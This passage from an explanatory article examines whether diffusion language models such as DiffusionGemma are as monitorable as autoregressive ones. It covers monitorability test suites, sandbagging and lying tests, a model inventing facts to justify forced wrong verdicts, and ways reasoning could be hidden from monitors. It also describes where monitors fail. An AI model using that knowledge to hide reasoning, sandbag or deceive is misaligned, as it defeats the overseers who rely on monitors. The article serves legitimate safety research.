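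Engels and colleagues suggest filtering out duplicates and tokens that resemble the finished text. But a broad filter could remove the evidence the monitor needs. In the invented sequence, the 3 that becomes "Gold" stands just before 37, which also contains a 3. If the filter used the rule from their study of the blends, which treats any match within ten positions as a guess about a nearby token, it would remove the 3. A safer filter would keep any prediction that stayed at one position for several steps and then changed.

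On a pessimistic reading, drafts are too garbled for a monitor to use even after filtering. The blood-type draft and the mixture of two sentences in the squares problem both support this. The successful detectors don't refute it, because TraceDet uses entropies and D²-Monitor uses internal vectors, not the draft's words. Chang and colleagues considered using representations of the words instead, but found this made the data extremely large and often caused numerical problems. Their results show that a trajectory contains useful information, but not that a person or a language model could follow the reasoning in it.

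The "Gold" example shows that people can sometimes follow the drafts, though the researchers knew what to look for and the text was short. Engels and colleagues would like a program that could look at a canvas and report, for example, that the model first wrote a 3 and then replaced it. They leave building it and testing whether drafts help a monitor to future work. For now, the drafts look most promising as a follow-up check when another signal, such as an answer that keeps changing, raises suspicion.

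All of this requires access to the drafts. Recording them from an open model takes little compute, and the whole study by Asaria and colleagues took less than an hour on one H100. With a closed model such as Mercury 3, outsiders see only what Inception chooses to return. Even if Inception returned a series of drafts, users couldn't tell whether those drafts contained everything the next step received.

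## Whether a monitor reading the output learns less

OpenAI already monitors its models' chains of thought to catch cheating. Engels and his team tested whether a monitor that reads only the output, not the drafts, can get as much information from DiffusionGemma as from Gemma 4. They found the two models about equally easy to monitor, but only half of their tests gave a usable comparison.

### Three kinds of test

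The tests come from a suite that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They call a model monitorable if a monitor can predict something about its behaviour from its reasoning. The reasoning has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it. The reasoning can leave out small steps that the monitor already knows, such as 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication.

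The monitor is a separate model, and it faces three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the prompt. For example, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice science question, run the question with and without it, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution. If a competition maths problem needs a certain theorem, the monitor has to find that theorem in the text.
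- Outcome-property tests ask about the result. In one, the model has to answer questions about a chart, but the researchers have removed the image. The monitor has to tell whether the model is lying about having done the task.

The usual score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 80 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and flagging at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

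Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it does so in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 50 percent with it. The hint then accounts for at least (50 − 20) / 50 = 60 percent of the hinted answers, by the same formula that Bürger and colleagues used. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the adjusted sensitivity as

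sensitivity = share of hinted answers flagged / share the hint accounts for

with a maximum of 1. A monitor that flags 45 percent of the hinted answers gets 45 / 60 = 0.75. Specificity becomes the geometric mean of two figures, one for runs without the hint and one for runs with it. If those are 0.95 and 0.85, the final score is 0.67.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that whether the hint caused a particular answer depends on what the model would have done without it, which nobody can observe in that run. So the score can't show whether the monitor flagged the right 60 percent. When a hint has little effect, a monitor can also get a high score by flagging runs at random. If the hint accounts for only 10 percent of the hinted answers, randomly flagging a tenth of all runs gives a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0.9 and a score of 0.9.

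### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues ran both models on 12 of the public datasets and kept six for the comparison:

| Kind | Dataset | What it tests | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | AIME | Competition maths with a hint | No |
| Intervention | DAFT | Science and maths with a hint | Yes |
| Intervention | GPQA | Graduate-level science with a hint | Yes |
| Intervention | GPQA Encoded | The same, with the hint in cipher | Yes |
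| Intervention | Memory Advice | Bias from personal details in stored memories of the user | No |
| Intervention | Scruples, first person | Flattery when the user tells an ethical dilemma as their own | No |
| Intervention | Scruples, suggest right | Flattery when the user thinks the storyteller did no wrong | No |
| Intervention | Scruples, suggest wrong | Flattery when the user thinks the storyteller did wrong | Yes |
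| Intervention | WMDP Sandbagging | Deliberate wrong answers after a threat to delete the model for showing dangerous knowledge | No |
| Process | AIME | Whether the reasoning contains the theorems needed | Yes |
| Process | GPQA Physics | The same, for physics | Yes |
| Outcome-property | Flaky Tools | Lying about a chart that the model never saw | No |

The paper presents the scores in a chart, with 95 percent intervals from repeated resampling of the results, and concludes that the two models are similarly monitorable. It doesn't list individual scores or define how close they must be to count as similar. A test of this kind can easily miss a moderate gap. If a dataset had 40 real cases and the monitor flagged 80 percent of them, the interval for sensitivity alone would extend about 12 points either way. In their forum post on the audit, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*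 (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues word the overall finding carefully, calling DiffusionGemma "not significantly less transparent than Gemma".

They dropped five of the nine intervention datasets because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. This was the right decision, since a monitor can't detect an influence that isn't there. OpenAI had run into the same problem during one of its training runs. The model had mostly stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so the sandbagging score was measuring chance differences between runs, and an apparent fall in the score made it look as if the model were learning to hide its intentions.

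Guan and colleagues have since tightened the procedure. They run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, use 60 percent of the runs to decide whether the effect is real, and calculate the score from the rest. If fewer than a tenth of the problems show a real effect, they report nothing. The audit doesn't specify whether it used this newer filter or the older one, which kept every problem with an apparent effect. With the older filter, about half of the problems on which a hint has no effect would pass by chance.

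DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on Flaky Tools, the only outcome-property test the audit ran. This is reassuring about the model, but it left the audit without a usable test of that kind. OpenAI's release also includes impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, but the audit didn't use them. The two datasets about deliberate deception, Flaky Tools and the sandbagging test, were both dropped. The remaining six cover whether the text reveals the influence of a hint or a user's opinion, and whether it contains the right theorem. They provide no direct evidence on whether a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma lying.

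*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six tests from the suite to see whether models that can control the form of their reasoning on request are harder to monitor. The relationship varied with the kind of test, so good results on one kind may not carry over to another.

### Which way the limits bias the result

The biggest limitation is that the responses ran over many canvases, so most of the reasoning was sequential, much as in Gemma 4. This makes DiffusionGemma look more monitorable than it would if it reasoned by diffusion alone. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning within a single canvas could be much less monitorable, and propose tests in which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens. Gemma 4 would need the same limit, so that the effect of diffusion could be separated from the effect of shorter reasoning.

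None of the six datasets confined hard reasoning to one canvas, where a diffusion model has its best chance of working something out over several passes without writing it down. The intervention tests barely measure this ability, because noticing a hint takes very little serial computation. The process tests come closer to measuring it, but a monitor can find a theorem in the text whether the model used it to reach the answer or added it afterwards. Both limitations would tend to hide a difference between the models.

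DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter than Gemma 4's on every dataset, which probably biases the result against it. OpenAI's 2025 study found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma might have scored higher at equal length. Engels and colleagues couldn't test this because developers can't set how much either model thinks. But the shortness is arguably part of what the comparison should measure, since training for speed cut DiffusionGemma's outputs almost in half and anyone who uses the model gets the shorter chains.

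The monitor also read the whole response, including the answer. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 come from monitors given only the chain of thought, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* likewise withheld the final answer. A monitor given both the hint and the answer can detect that they match even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. This would raise both models' scores and could hide a gap in how much their reasoning reveals.

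The comparison makes it unlikely that DiffusionGemma's long responses are far harder to monitor than Gemma 4's for the influences tested. It provides much weaker evidence about diffusion as a way of reasoning.

### Readable text with steps missing

A single score also doesn't show why a monitor failed. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, separate two possible causes. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades each from 0 to 4. A full proof in a language the user can't read has high coverage but no legibility, while a fluent paragraph that skips the main calculation is legible but has low coverage.

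They checked the grader by damaging good chains of thought. Putting the text into code or an invented language cut legibility to half or less. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, and often left legibility unchanged. They then graded five autoregressive models on hard problems, counting only correct answers:

| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
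| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Nobody seems to have published these scores for a diffusion model. DiffusionGemma would probably score well on legibility, since Engels and colleagues found its finished text similar in character to that of autoregressive models. Coverage is less certain, because the model can overwrite a step on the canvas, as in the "Gold" example.

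Even a perfect coverage score would be less reassuring for a diffusion model than for an autoregressive one. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a person could reach the answer from the text, and they explicitly leave aside whether the model reached it that way. They choose hard problems, on which an autoregressive model is unlikely to settle on an answer before writing its reasoning. A diffusion model might do so even on these problems, then write a complete justification that gets a perfect score.

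### Tests of whether the reasoning matters to the answer

No later study seems to have run the OpenAI suite on LLaDA, Dream or Mercury, or repeated it on DiffusionGemma. The finding of similar monitorability therefore comes from a single pair of models, and Google DeepMind made one of them from the other. The closest thing to independent support is the October 2026 work on looped models, which found no consistent loss of monitorability.

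A few experiments have tested the related property of faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had LLaDA judge 500 real-world claims as true or false, with evidence in the prompt. Each response had to fit in 64 tokens, so the justification couldn't spread over many canvases. LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

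Devasier then placed a wrong verdict on the canvas and let LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44 percent of cases, the text contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one, which would alert a monitor. In the other 56 percent, LLaDA defended the wrong verdict, usually with bad logic and sometimes with made-up facts. When it had to reject the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, it invented a confirmation date in September. A monitor could catch this by checking the evidence, which contained no dates, but not by reading the justification alone.

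The justification also influenced the verdict. Devasier gave LLaDA these same justifications, blanked out giveaway words such as "true" and "false", and let it fill in only the verdict. It was right 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent when it had justifications written by people. So LLaDA uses a justification that is already on the canvas, even though it normally reaches its verdict before writing one.

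Holding back the verdict until LLaDA had written 90 percent of the justification lowered accuracy from 86.2 to 71.9 percent, whereas delaying the answer had helped in the arithmetic tests by Yeom and colleagues. Fact-checking with the evidence supplied is probably easy enough that LLaDA's own commentary mostly adds errors. Devasier doesn't claim that the result extends to advanced mathematics. He also didn't force wrong verdicts on an autoregressive model, so the 56 percent figure isn't evidence that diffusion models rationalize more than autoregressive ones. Gemma 2, which is autoregressive, also invented facts when Cox and colleagues pushed it towards a wrong answer.

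*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?* describes a similar test on DiffusionGemma. The experimenters replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. The problems ranged from trick questions with a tempting wrong answer to hard arithmetic. On harder problems, replacing the reasoning changed the answer more often, and the model settled on its answer later when the reasoning was left intact. When the answer depended heavily on the reasoning, the model settled on the reasoning first; otherwise, it settled on the answer first.

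This is encouraging, because the written reasoning seems to matter most on the problems where a monitor most needs it. But the random tokens may also have disrupted the network in general, or removed a copy of the answer that it would otherwise have repeated. There is also no matching experiment on Gemma 4, the model DiffusionGemma came from, so we can't tell whether DiffusionGemma justifies its answers after the fact more often than Gemma 4 does.

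## Whether the findings will hold for larger models and heavier training

The audit results come from one 25-billion-parameter model with short canvases. Engels and colleagues say their findings depend heavily on DiffusionGemma's design and training, and may reflect an immature training method rather than a lasting property of diffusion models. Sheffield and colleagues, who suspect that diffusion models reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, expect the gap to widen if companies deploy diffusion models at scale and train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. Neither group has tested a larger diffusion model.

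### Longer canvases

DiffusionGemma writes in canvases of 256 tokens, and its reasoning can carry over from one canvas to the next only as finished text. With thinking on, its output averages 883 tokens on school arithmetic problems and 6,445 on AIME 2026, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. A 1,024-token canvas would fit the average arithmetic solution, and an 8,192-token canvas would fit the average AIME solution, so the model could rewrite the first line of its reasoning after reaching the conclusion.

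A diffusion model with a canvas long enough for a whole solution could also erase an entire failed approach, much as DiffusionGemma erased wrong answers in an example from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 both had to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and state the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, then worked out −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading answer also started at −1, but it changed to −15 and then to −25, and the finished text contains only −25.

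For now, longer blocks tend to make models worse at maths. *T★* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested SDAR, a family of masked diffusion models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, at block lengths from 4 to 64 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the blocks got longer, most of all in the smaller models. If that pattern continues, longer blocks will become more practical as models grow.

### Larger models

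Larger models can also do more work in a single pass. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that recent autoregressive models can combine several facts and complete longer tasks without a chain of thought. If diffusion models improve in the same way, they will do more hidden work between drafts, even if every draft is readable.

Larger size alone doesn't seem to make diffusion models write less strictly from left to right. The 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 follows that order more strictly than DiffusionGemma, though the two also differ in design and training. Autoregressive models are changing too. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than the company's earlier models.

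### Vectors trained for later steps

A bigger change would be to train the vectors passed between steps to be useful to later steps, as MetaState does with its memory. Gradients sent back through a vector give the direction in which to change each of its numbers to improve a later prediction, regardless of what the vector would mean to a reader.

Sheffield and colleagues consider gradients through the intermediate states especially likely to make those states hard to monitor. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less directly, by making successful drafts more likely. They point out that its search stays mostly within the range of text the model learned to produce from human writing.

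Developers could also drop the step that turns DiffusionGemma's predictions into a weighted average of word embeddings. Engels and colleagues say their results depend on this projection, among other choices. Without it, the vector would not have to be a blend of words, and reducing it to a few likely tokens might discard information the model needs.

Better performance could tempt developers to use intermediate steps that aren't tied to tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a continuous method, Embedded Language Flows, that substantially outperformed discrete models. It uses unrestricted vectors until the last step and doesn't train the earlier steps to match tokens. Engels and colleagues hope to read such vectors with natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another network's activations in words.

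### What reinforcement learning has changed so far

Engels and colleagues audited DiffusionGemma after its reinforcement-learning stage, so vectors can stay readable after at least a moderate amount of such training. That stage probably made the finished text easier to read, because it eliminated most of the model's collapses into repeated tokens.

Nobody seems to have compared how legible DiffusionGemma's drafts were before and after this stage. The stage also trained the model to finish in fewer steps, so its effects might differ from those of a long training run aimed only at correct answers.

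Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to diffusion models because the exact probability of a finished text is impractical to calculate. d1, an early method from Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), therefore used an approximation based on LLaDA's finished text. Newer methods train on the denoising steps themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026), Kunde, Doudi and colleagues treat each step as a decision and, as in DCoLT, reward drafts for what they lead to. They estimate how much a step helped by having the model complete the draft in one pass, and use entropy to choose which steps to train on.

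Xia and colleagues measured how this kind of training affects the order in which a model fills in tokens. They used TraceRL, which spreads the reward for a correct answer over the tokens fixed at each step. Their method, T★, applies TraceRL to short blocks first, then doubles the block length and repeats. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter SDAR on MATH-500. "Leftmost" is the percentage of tokens that the model placed in the leftmost remaining blank.

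| Block length | Training | Leftmost (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 91.5 | 55.9 |
| 8 | TraceRL | 98.4 | 60.2 |
| 8 | T★ | 85.4 | 63.4 |
| 16 | None | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| 16 | TraceRL | 82.4 | 54.4 |
| 16 | T★ | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 32 | None | 74.3 | 54.2 |
| 32 | TraceRL | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| 32 | T★ | 73.0 | 59.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the leftmost share in some cases and lowered it in others, by no more than about 7 points. Block length had a larger effect. Before any reinforcement learning, the share was 17 points lower with blocks of 32 tokens than with blocks of 8. The true difference may be larger, because the measure counts tokens placed in the same step as placed from left to right, and the longer blocks had more such tokens.

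These models are small, and their blocks are at most an eighth as long as DiffusionGemma's canvas. Xia and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens because their software became unstable with much larger blocks. Training also failed when they applied TraceRL directly to 16-token blocks, with accuracy on MATH-500 eventually collapsing to about 30 percent. Heavy reinforcement learning on long canvases may therefore take some time to become practical.

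Training can also change the model's uncertainty, which some monitors use as a warning sign. *DTCA* (2026) describes a method that adjusts updates according to changes in entropy. Late in training, the model's entropy for number tokens was 0.063 nats below its early level with this adjustment and 0.208 nats above it without. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms.) A detector calibrated on one version might be less accurate on the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) reports that, in maths and code, over 80 percent of tokens already have a probability of at least 90 percent when the sampler places them. Changes in uncertainty may therefore matter most for the remaining tokens.

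None of these measurements tests whether a person or another model can follow the drafts. They give no sign that reinforcement learning has made diffusion reasoning unreadable, but they would probably miss a gradual change in what the words mean to the model.

### Why models may keep reasoning in words

Pretraining may be harder to undo than these worries suggest. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025) lists several reasons why natural language could be a strong local optimum, meaning that small departures from it make a model worse even if a distant alternative would be better. Pretraining text contains reasoning written in words, and no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists to learn from. Retraining a model to reason in vectors takes compute. The model also has to write emails, essays and code, so if it reasoned in unfamiliar concepts, it would have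 to translate them.

DiffusionGemma fits this argument reasonably well. Its projection guarantees that the vectors are blends of word embeddings, but not that the likely words are sensible guesses at the nearby text. They mostly are, perhaps because the model started from Gemma 4 and was trained comparatively briefly to use the vectors.

Arike also explains how this could change. AI companies once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the company had used similar amounts for each. The more compute a company uses for later training, the more feasible it becomes to move a model away from human language. Even then, a model might keep using ordinary tokens while their meanings drifted, which Arike treats as a separate problem from reasoning in vectors.

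One of the obstacles Arike describes is smaller for diffusion models. A recurrent model that feeds its internal state from each token to the next can't process all the tokens in a passage in parallel during training, which makes pretraining inefficient. Diffusion models train on a whole canvas at once, and ordinary self-conditioning adds just one extra pass for some examples. Diffusion may therefore be a more efficient way to introduce vectors than the recurrent designs Arike mainly discusses.

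### Auditing each new design

Engels and colleagues want developers to run a transparency audit on every new architecture that does more of its computation in vectors. The audit would repeat the team's tests of DiffusionGemma's serial depth, vectors and monitorability. It could catch changes that aren't apparent from a description of the architecture, such as vectors that stopped resembling words after heavy reinforcement learning.

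An audit happens after training, when the developer has already paid for the model and has more reason to release it. It can also miss reasoning that appears only on rare problems or within one canvas. Cutting down the vectors requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders couldn't do this with Mercury 3 unless Inception gave them that access. The comparison with Gemma 4 was unusually clean because DiffusionGemma was derived from it. A diffusion model trained from scratch would have no such counterpart.

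The results may not apply after further training either. The released DiffusionGemma solved none of the Sudokus in one test. Its developers then trained small add-on modules with about 8 million parameters on solved puzzles, which takes only two data-centre graphics chips. Accuracy rose to 84.4 percent, in about 11 steps per puzzle. The fine-tuned model outputs the completed grid directly, without written working. This shows that someone can teach the model to solve a hard problem within one canvas with little hardware. The model's drafts may still be readable, but the audit didn't cover this version.

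Engels and colleagues suggest training DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising and keep that reasoning out of its answer. If an audit failed to detect the hidden reasoning, finding none in another model would be less reassuring.

Developers can also overstate a favourable audit. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites the audit by Engels and colleagues as evidence that the model's algorithmic transparency is preserved, which is a stronger claim than they make.

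### Reporting serial depth

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to publish regular reports on the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Companies would also publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning.

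The proposal doesn't require a report before training, though a developer could already publish a planned model's depth. Under the stricter Redwood measure, a report would flag Loopholing and MetaState as well as DiffusionGemma, because they pass vectors between steps.

Measuring depth would miss most of the effects of longer canvases. Going from 256 to 4,096 positions adds only four rounds to a sum over the canvas, so depth would barely change unless the model also took more steps. Depth also stays the same if reinforcement learning garbles a model's drafts. Sheffield and colleagues mention another gap, which is that a model with low depth could learn to hide information in its text by copying the outputs of a model with high depth.

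Redwood Research therefore also asks for stress tests. Researchers would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then use prompts or fine-tuning to get it to complete the side task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. These tests could reveal garbled or hidden reasoning that a depth figure misses, but they require a finished model and work only if the researchers can elicit that reasoning.

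A commenter in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* likewise favours commitments on both architecture and monitorability, arguing that tests of monitorability alone will overestimate safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight.

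Redwood Research would limit the reports to general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. That would exclude DiffusionGemma and probably Mercury 3, so companies might not have to report on any diffusion model until one came much closer to the frontier.
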